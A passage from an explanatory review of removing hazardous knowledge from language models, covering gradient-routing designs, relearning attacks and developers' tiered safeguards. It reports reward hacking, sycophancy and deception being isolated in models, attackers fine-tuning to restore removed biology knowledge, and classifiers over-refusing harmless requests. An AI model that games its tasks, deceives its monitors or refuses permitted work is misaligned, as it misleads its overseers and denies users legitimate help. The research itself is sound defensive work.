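| Qwen | 0.89 | 0.08 | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Gemma | 0.77 | 0.08 | 94.5% | 12.7% |
| OLMo | 0.43 | 0.11 | 49.5% | 75.7% |

GRAFT removed most of the recklessness from all three models, but on Gemma it removed most of the history too. The flagged answers contained both, so the forget adapter learned both. Africa and Holmes tuned the learning rate for each model, but no setting they tried fixed this on Gemma.

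Training on narrow bad advice can also make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects. When the prompt asked for dangerous sports advice, 54% of Qwen's answers to eight general questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with none with GRAFT. A broad change in behaviour can therefore end up in a removable part, at least when it comes from a single set of examples and the developer has flagged all of them.

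GRAFT worked less well on other traits. When Africa and Holmes trained Qwen on answers that agreed with the user, it endorsed users' wrong answers 44% of the time with the forget adapter attached and 53% without it, so the adapter had not captured the trait. On OLMo, removing the adapter lowered the rate from 31% to 12%. A Gemma model trained on abusive replies wrote nonsense once the adapter was removed. GRAFT failed in 3 of the 23 combinations of task and model.

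Ward and colleagues' forget adapter also seems to have learned something narrower than a general tendency to cheat. They took the model trained on the arithmetic puzzle and gave it programming problems in a similar format. With the forget adapter on, it hacked on 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model, and mostly in a way it had never practised. Deleting the adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%. But in four of five variants that looked less like the original puzzle, the adapter made almost no difference to hacking, and deleting it lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

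Deception could be even harder to isolate. *The Point of No Return* (2026) gives some reason for hope. In each of four reasoning models, it found that altering the activity of a particular group of fewer than 10% of the attention heads made the model less likely to commit to a deceptive answer. This also worked in settings that had not been used to find the heads. However, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) found, in guessing games and simulated stock trading, that deceptive-looking behaviour can arise without the mechanism proposed to explain it. If several mechanisms produce similar lies, routing examples of one may leave the others in the retain adapter.

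The developer would also need examples to flag, but the monitor misses any deception that succeeds. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to do without flags. It used a steering vector to give one adapter an initial bias towards hacking, in the hope that the adapter would attract the right gradients. This suppressed about 63% of hacking, whereas methods with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

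## Does removed knowledge stay removed?

Most of the experiments so far tested a model straight after removal, but few models stay unchanged after that. Developers train them to be assistants, companies adapt them to their own documents, and anyone with the weights can train them on anything. Removed knowledge can return during this further training or without it.

### Leakage, relearning and inference

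Some knowledge reappears because it was never removed. Leakage puts it in weights that remain after ablation, and a test right after ablation may miss it if something else stops the model from using it. Jin and colleagues cite Doshi and Stickland (2024), who found that fine-tuning on unrelated data restored knowledge that post-hoc unlearning had apparently removed. According to Ghosal and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered such knowledge through quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

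A network with two weights in sequence shows why hidden knowledge can return so quickly. Let h = a·x and y = c·h, where x is 1 and the right answer is 1. Suppose unlearning sets c to 0 but leaves a at 1, so the output is 0. One training step at a learning rate of 0.5 raises c to 0.5, which brings the output halfway to the right answer. A network that never learned the answer might start with both weights at 0.1. The same step raises each weight only to about 0.15, and the output to about 0.02. Both outputs were near 0 before the step, but the first network recovered faster because unlearning had left a at 1.

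A network can also relearn virology from scratch. Removal can't prevent this, so what matters is how much text and computing power the relearning takes.

A model can also infer things that weren't in its training data, as the NULLs experiment on Wikipedia showed. Matching a filtered model doesn't prevent this, because the filtered model can make the same inferences.

A prompt can supply removed knowledge that the model can't infer, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with SGTM, their version of gradient routing. They cite *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a prompt can always reintroduce removed knowledge. Shilov and colleagues therefore see removal as one safeguard among several. The tests below cover only knowledge that returns through further training.

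### Telling relearning from remembering

Researchers measure relearning in two main ways. They can train the model on forget data until its loss falls to an ordinary model's, then report how many steps or tokens this took. Or they can train it for a fixed amount and report how much of the knowledge came back.

Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time means little without a reliable comparison. If a model answers correctly after 50 training steps, the training may have taught it the answer or only restored access to knowledge it already had. A filtered model provides a comparison because it has to learn from scratch whatever the filter kept out. If an ablated model needs as much text as the filtered one, deletion worked about as well as never training on the forget data. If it needs much less, it probably still had some of the knowledge.

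However, a filtered model requires its own pretraining run, and researchers seldom have one for a large model. Deeb and Roger's test, which trains the model on some of the removed facts and asks about others, works without it. They used the years of historical events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones taken out. In each case, they retrained the model, usually the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The figure of at least 88% that they found for post-hoc unlearning is a ratio:

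recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Guessing keeps this ratio well above zero. If the original model scores 75% on a four-option test, a model that has forgotten everything still scores about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 33%. But a rate of 88% is far above what guessing could produce.

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people, then tried to make it unlearn them. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust for facts added by fine-tuning than for facts learned in pretraining. Tests that use invented people may therefore overestimate how robust unlearning is.

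### What happened when researchers trained the models further

The table brings together the relearning tests for removable designs. The percentages are scores on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Design and model | Training after removal | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing (2024), 28 million parameters | 64 forget stories | About as resistant as RMU when every story had a label | Filtering was more resistant |
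| Gradient routing (2024), 0.7 billion | Two virology papers, 20 steps | Virology loss 0.18 above its original level | Loss on general text 0.03 above its original level |
| SGTM, 254 million | Biology articles mixed with other text | Regained baseline loss after 92 million biology tokens | Strict filter 92 million, weak filter 85 million, RMU 13 million |
| GRAM and LoRA, 50 million to 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens from each removed domain | Close to filtering at all seven sizes | Filtered model of each size |
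| NULLs, Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning to restore knowledge of the books | No faster than in a model that had never trained on them | Post-hoc unlearning reversed in under 10 steps |
| REX, Qwen3.5 | 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning | Rose from 32.4% to 42.8% | RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3% |
| REX, Intern-S2 | 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning | Rose from 29.6% to 55.0% | 83.4% before removal |

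The tests differed too much to rank the designs by these results. The amount of training ranged from two papers to 250 million tokens. REX's test used the most, but it was not an attack. Jin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning data and left out its life-science subsets. In the other tests, researchers deliberately trained the models on the material that the developer had removed.

### A damaged model can look resistant

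In their experiment on stories about trees, Cloud and colleagues retrained each model on 64 forget stories after ablation and recorded its lowest loss on other forget stories. Retraining undid most of RMU's effect. The routed model ended with a higher loss than the RMU model, but it was also worse at stories in general. After correcting for this, Cloud and colleagues found the two about equally resistant to retraining. Applying RMU to a model that had already gone through routing and ablation worked better than either method alone.

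When some forget stories had no label, routing was more resistant than both RMU and filtering, as absorption would predict.

Shilov and colleagues checked for the same kind of damage in their Wikipedia model. In the main test, they updated all the weights of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, with about 260,000 biology tokens in each step. The RMU model reached the baseline's biology loss within 50 steps, the weakly filtered model after 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models after 350. These step counts are all multiples of 25, so the difference between 325 and 350 may be just the interval between two measurements.

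The SGTM model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered ones, which might have made it learn more slowly. To rule this out, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general knowledge was about as good as the SGTM model's. SGTM then took about as long as the weak filter, and stayed ahead of the strict filter for roughly the first 100 steps.

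In this second test, the SGTM model at first regained biology faster than the weakly filtered model, though their losses later converged. Shilov and colleagues infer that ablation had removed some of the biology only superficially. The high biology loss straight after ablation, which the baseline would reach with about 1% of its training compute, therefore overstated how much SGTM had removed compared with the weak filter.

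Wikipedia's biology articles came to about 137 million tokens. To catch up, the strictly filtered model needed two thirds as much text, which is a large collection for an attacker to find. But it caught up in 350 steps, less than 4% of the 9,689 steps in pretraining, and each step processed about as much text as a pretraining step. Once someone has the text, restoring a missing subject takes far less compute than training a new model.

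### Half a million tokens at seven sizes

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on much less data. For each removed domain, they trained a copy of the model on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens. They trained for up to 200 epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on other text from the domain. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that more data or computing power would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

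GRAM and LoRA both stayed close to filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With all three methods, fine-tuning restored a smaller share of the removed knowledge as models grew. But the attacker's data was fixed at half a million tokens, which is about a fifth of the virology text used to train the smallest baseline and only 0.2% of that used for the largest. Roland and colleagues say the trend is to be expected with a fixed budget. Testing whether larger models are harder to attack would require increasing the attacker's data with model size.

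The experiment on children's stories shows why a filtered model is a necessary comparison. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 stories or story excerpts from each removed topic. GRAM's compute ratio on these topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86. The filtered models had never trained on the removed topics, yet their ratio rose by the same amount, from 0.78 to 0.87, so GRAM's rise doesn't by itself show that knowledge had remained in the core. LoRA's ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.77. With MaxEnt, a post-hoc method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about forget data, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so almost all the removed knowledge came back. MaxEnt also lost most of its effect in the 800-million-parameter experiment.

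GRAM's resistance also depends on its auxiliary spread, the probability that sensitive text trains the core. The ratio after fine-tuning rose from 0.78 at a spread of 0 to 0.97, close to full recovery, at a spread of 1.

### When nobody is trying to restore anything

The REX test fine-tuned models on far more data, but none of it was chosen to teach biology. RMU cut Qwen3.5's biology score by 39 points, and fine-tuning restored 34 of them, or 87%. After REX, Qwen3.5 regained 10 of the 51 points it had lost, about 20%, and Intern-S2 regained 25 of 54, or 47%.

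The data contained no life-science subsets, so it probably taught the models little new biology. Much of the increase must have come from knowledge that was still in the weights, or from the models becoming better at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer would be enough to reach Qwen3.5's 42.8%, but Intern-S2's 55.0% is harder to explain this way. That score suggests that REX left substantial hazardous knowledge in Intern-S2, which fits with excision alone having lowered its score only to 64.3%.

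The procedure also gave REX an advantage that a released model would not have. In Jin and colleagues' design, the developer reattaches the removable experts before this fine-tuning and deletes them afterwards, so hazardous text that slips into the data can go to experts that will be deleted. A company that fine-tunes the public model does not have these experts. There is also no filtered version of these models for comparison, because making one would require pretraining a 35-billion-parameter model from scratch.

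### Has anyone tried a large targeted attack?

The largest targeted attack in this research tested filtering rather than a removable design. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining text, and a determined group could collect more.

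Among the removable designs, SGTM faced the most demanding attack, because Shilov and colleagues kept retraining the model until the knowledge had fully returned. But their model was small, and the removed subject was biology from an encyclopaedia. GRAM was tested on real virology papers in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but with about 200 times less data. No experiment combined a large model, hazardous text and an attack that used a lot of data. There is therefore good evidence that GRAM and LoRA resist a casual attacker as well as filtering does, but this has not been tested against a persistent attacker.

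### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer whose model has already finished training can't use a removable design, but might still be able to make unlearning last. Lee, Foote and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind gradient routing, describe a way to do this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025).

Researchers first tested an ideal case, in which they trained a model that had learned the unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen it. A little fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back, so the training had changed the model's behavior without removing the underlying capability.

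They then trained a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. This student learned the behaviour but not the hidden ability. In the chain of two weights, unlearning left a at 1 and c at 0. Training a student only to match outputs of 0 does not push its own a up to 1, so the student does not inherit the head start.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student as a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly overwritten by noise. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair. On purpose-built language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power. Distillation also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. The developer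 can keep the original model for approved users, but must then run two complete models instead of one with a removable part.

### Sealing the gradients

After filtering or ablation, a model can still learn the missing subject in the normal way. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make that subject hard to learn.

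They first show that a model's answers are a poor guide to how easily it will learn. They used Qwen3.5-2B and TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and kept 20 of the authors out of the model's training. They applied several unlearning methods to a few facts about each of these authors, then trained the models on other facts about the same people. A score for how readily a model reproduces the text rose from 0.03 to 0.26 after RMU, and from 0.11 to 0.33 after NPO, another unlearning method. The RMU model started with the lower score, but its score rose slightly more.

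The proposed defence uses ReLU, a common type of neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Adding one to the chain of two weights gives h = max(0, a·x). If a is −3 and c is 1, the output is 0, as it was after ordinary unlearning, but now both weights have a gradient of 0. The gradient for c is proportional to h, which is 0, and a small change in a does not change the output. Training on this example therefore changes neither weight.

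To build this into a model, Li and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. They train a disposable copy on a sample of forbidden text and note which neurons' inputs rise most.
2. They return to the original model and train it to push the inputs of those neurons far below zero on forbidden text.
3. During the same training, they suppress forbidden answers and use ordinary text to preserve general ability.

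The disposable copy is useful for predicting where an attack will take effect. Across the network, the neurons that changed most in the copy also tended to change most when the researchers trained the model on different facts (a rank correlation of 0.62). But when they blocked all updates through the highest-ranked 10% of neurons, the attack still achieved about three quarters of its usual gain through other parts of the network.

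Li and colleagues report that sealed models resisted training on forbidden material better than models treated with earlier unlearning methods, on both TOFU and WMDP. This resistance is less certain than a filtered model's for two reasons. First, many current language models use smoother functions instead of ReLU. These functions have small but nonzero gradients for negative inputs, so sealing slows learning without stopping it. Second, whoever has the weights chooses how to train them. Li and colleagues define success as resistance to every attack in a broad class, with any optimiser and training schedule, but an experiment can try only some of these attacks.

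Sealing also makes relearning time a poor test of removal. Deeb and Roger had already warned that the measure is unreliable for methods designed to slow fine-tuning, because a model can be slow to relearn something that its weights still contain. If a developer sealed a model after ablating a module, a slow recovery would no longer show whether the ablation had worked, so the developer would have to run the relearning test before sealing.

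## What does removability cost, and will developers adopt it?

Filtering the training data is already about as durable a way to remove knowledge as any removable design tested so far. A removable design is therefore worth having only if it costs less than filtering or does something filtering can't, such as supply several versions of one model.

### What each design costs

The table compares the main designs, but the figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. For filtering, GRAM and LoRA, general performance is measured by the compute ratio, where 1 means the model performs as well as an ordinary one.

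| Design | Training compute | Parameters or storage | General performance | Labels needed | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | One run per version | One full model per version | 0.99 | All sensitive text | A classifier |
| SGTM | One run | None added | 5–6% behind an ordinary model | Some sensitive text | Gradient masks |
| GRAM | One run | MLPs grow by 10% per domain | 0.96 | Domain labels, with some gaps | Modules, separate optimisers, new serving software |
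| LoRA adapters | One run, split between base model and adapters | Same as GRAM | 0.95 | All sensitive text | Mostly existing tools |
| NULLs | One run | 8,500 neurons per layer, 600 in use | Close to an ordinary model on four tests | A source for every document | Masks, and a search for the right one |
| REX | 9 to 270 million tokens on a finished model | Eight more experts per layer | MMLU down 1 to 6 points | A sample of sensitive text | Tuning for each model |
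| FlexOlmo | A public model, then 50 billion tokens per owner | 4.3 billion parameters per owner | 47.8, against 51.5 with pooled data and twice the compute | None within an owner's data | A shared starting model |
| SILO | One run on permitted text | Up to a billion datastore entries | Perplexity 12.0, against 11.3 for Pythia | A licence for every document | A search for every token |

Shilov and colleagues put SGTM's loss of general knowledge at 5% of training compute in one part of their paper and 6% in another. Their filtered models did better than an ordinary model, by 10% with the weak filter and 15% with the strict one, because they trained on more general articles in place of those removed. SGTM was therefore 15 to 20 percentage points behind filtering. The gap would probably be smaller where sensitive text is rarer. Biology made up 3.7% of the training text here. In GRAM's experiments,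 the four sensitive domains made up 1%, and filtering gave no such advantage.

A GRAM model takes more parameters to store than to run. With one module on, it uses at most 10% more parameters in each MLP layer, but the developer has to store all four modules, which together add 40%. In the 800-million-parameter model, the modules total 197 million parameters and make the whole model about a quarter larger. LoRA adapters of the same size need as much extra storage. The public version of GRAM is no larger than an ordinary model because its modules have been deleted.

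To keep training compute equal, Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training by the factor

λ = compute for the ordinary model / compute for GRAM at full length,

where compute is roughly the number of tokens times the parameters active on each. Suppose a fifth of the tokens use a module of 49 million parameters. The average is then 800 + 0.2 × 49, or about 810 million active parameters, and λ is about 0.99. The developer gives up only about 1% of the training text.

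GRAM also complicates the training software, which has to keep each module's gradients separate when one update combines several kinds of text. Roland and colleagues do this by running each frozen part on a view of its weights that gives the same output but collects no gradient. But GRAM's core has the same design as an ordinary model, so they could reuse the learning rates and batch sizes they had tuned for the baseline.

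FlexOlmo grows much faster. At two bytes per parameter, the public model needs 14 gigabytes of memory and the version with eight experts needs 74. Computation need not keep growing with every new owner, because the router can keep choosing four experts per token. Shi and colleagues found that MMLU scores levelled off at four. In another test, a version with three experts scored 52.8 on average, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute, but the three-expert version needed 2.5 times as much compute to run.

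Datastores require extra storage and search time. If each stored vector has 1,000 numbers of two bytes, a billion entries take up 2 terabytes before compression, compared with 2.6 gigabytes for the weights of SILO's main network. A nearest-neighbour model also searches the datastore for every token it generates. At 10 milliseconds per search, a 500-token answer would take an extra 5 seconds. These figures are illustrative, and a developer could reduce both the storage and the delay with compression and faster search. A system that puts retrieved passages in the prompt searches only once per question but has a longer prompt to process.

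### Five versions from one run

Roland and colleagues compared five capability profiles, which took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM, a saving of 80%. All 16 possible profiles would take 16 runs with filtering and still only one with GRAM. Few developers would pay for 16 runs, so the larger saving would mostly let them offer versions they would otherwise not make.

A developer that wants only one filtered model saves no compute by using GRAM, because either method takes one training run. GRAM's general performance was also slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. If longer training could make up the difference, GRAM would take about 3% more compute than filtering for one version and roughly half as much for two.

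A developer could also train one filtered base model and fine-tune a complete copy for each domain. At 800 million parameters, this performed about as well as GRAM with the same total training compute, but it leaves five complete models to store and serve. LoRA adapters, like GRAM, avoid this because they share one base model, so the five-to-one saving is a reason to choose either method over filtering but doesn't favor GRAM over LoRA. GRAM's advantages over LoRA are that several domains work together and that it works better when labels are missing.

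### Serving different users together

A server normally processes many users' requests in one batch so that it reads the model's weights from memory only once. Batching is harder when only some of the users are allowed to use the virology module. The server can run the module only on the permitted requests, but it must then separate them from the others at every layer. Or it can run the module on every request and multiply the output by 0 for users without permission. The second method is simpler, but it wastes computation, and one mistake in the permissions would give a member of the public access to the virology module.

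Roland and colleagues cite S-LoRA, a system that serves thousands of LoRA adapters at once, as a way to share a base model, but they did not test an equivalent for GRAM. Servers often save intermediate results for text that many prompts share, such as the developer's instructions. A module changes these results in the layers after it, so every capability profile would need its own saved copy.

Alternatively, the developer could use separate servers for each profile. The public servers would hold no sensitive modules, so a mistake in the permissions could not switch one on. But the servers for a rarely used profile would stand idle much of the time.

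### Obstacles before and after pretraining

Nobody has yet trained a GRAM model further to turn it into an assistant. A developer would have to decide which modules run during this training and label any examples that touch on a sensitive domain. Text written by other models could be a particular problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists such text among the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If a model with all its modules on wrote training examples and nobody labelled them, they could carry sensitive knowledge into the core, though nobody has measured this risk.

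Each version would also need safety tests. The system card covers seven areas of testing for two configurations of one model, and Anthropic ran many of the tests on only one of them. A developer with 16 profiles would have to test many more configurations or assume that the untested ones behave like the tested ones.

The developer must choose the domains before pretraining, but its view of what is dangerous may change. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept most of Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions but let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It could do this by adjusting the safeguards. If one module had held the knowledge needed both to find vulnerabilities and to exploit them, Anthropic would have had to give the public both abilities or neither. A developer that uses adapters can add a domain later, but only if it kept that domain out of the base model.

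Finer modules may not solve this problem, because finding a flaw and exploiting it require much of the same knowledge. When abilities overlap this much, removing the dangerous ones also makes the model less useful to ordinary users. The SGTM model, for example, lost knowledge of medicine and chemistry along with biology.

### What developers do now

Anthropic does not use GRAM in its production models, which currently have tiers of safeguards instead. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at release.

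Anthropic judges that this model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The public version therefore contains knowledge that a removable design would try to remove, and its safety depends on the safeguards. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also offers the model's abilities for a single purpose. Its Claude Security product, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it without direct access to the model.

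Fable 5, released in June, passed certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This is a little like switching off a module, since a weaker model writes the answer. But the system must first recognise the request as risky, so an attacker who disguises it well enough still reaches the stronger model.

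The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with different weights that OpenAI fine-tuned for verified security professionals. It answers sensitive questions that the standard model blocks, and it can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI added permissions and skills to the restricted version, whereas a removable design takes knowledge out of the public one. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, in August 2026.

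GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability, which means it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The public can use Astra for defensive work such as code review but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Its advanced cybersecurity functions go first to a group of testers and later to members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

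The safeguards OpenAI describes for Astra are training to refuse harmful requests, protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. All of these limit what the model does with its knowledge, but we can't tell from them whether the testers' version also has different weights.

Developers have been more willing to adopt data filtering. Shilov and colleagues say that developers of leading models increasingly filter their pretraining data, and cite documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Filtering doesn't change the network, so it works with existing training and serving software.

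### Reasons to adopt removable designs, and reasons not to

Current safeguards frustrate some legitimate customers. Axios reports that many cyber defenders get frequent refusals from leading models. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Roland and colleagues add in their forum post that developers must retune refusals and classifiers for every release.

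Safeguards can also delay a release. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the Critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). With a removable cybersecurity module, OpenAI might have released the rest of the model sooner. This is conjecture and assumes that the module would have held most of the dangerous ability. But in GRAM's experiments, a model without its cybersecurity module could still predict cybersecurity papers fairly well.

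Developers have a stronger reason to adopt removability if they release open weights, because users can then switch off the developer's classifiers. If a developer deletes the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, as Roland and colleagues suggest, one training run could produce an open model for everyone and a complete model for vetted customers. A developer that plans to publish only one version could filter the training data instead.

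Copyright and privacy give data owners a different reason to want removability. Shi and colleagues mention licences that expire or forbid commercial use, and privacy laws that stop hospitals and financial firms from sharing data. Deleting the FlexOlmo expert trained on a publisher's text removes the text's influence on the weights, as long as no other part of the system learned from it. A classifier can stop a model from repeating the text but leaves that influence in place. Shi and colleagues only simulated the data owners, and they describe the law on training data as uncertain, so their experiments don't show whether a court would accept deleting an expert as compliance.

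Regulation could encourage or discourage adoption, depending on what it requires. Anthropic says its compliance framework sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks under rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If regulators accept classifiers as sufficient to reduce those risks, developers have little legal reason to redesign pretraining. A rule that public models must lack certain knowledge would give them a reason, but they could also comply by filtering the training data.

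Competition probably discourages developers from adopting removal. Even a few percent of the compute for a leading model is expensive, and a mistake in a new training method could spoil the whole run. Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. A company that removed virology from its public model could also lose users who are biologists to a rival that kept the knowledge behind a classifier.

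If developers adopt a removable design, they seem most likely to start with adapters on a filtered base model. This too is conjecture, but developers already filter data, and software for serving many adapters exists. They could also test an adapter on one sensitive domain without changing how they pretrain the base model, except to leave out that domain's text.
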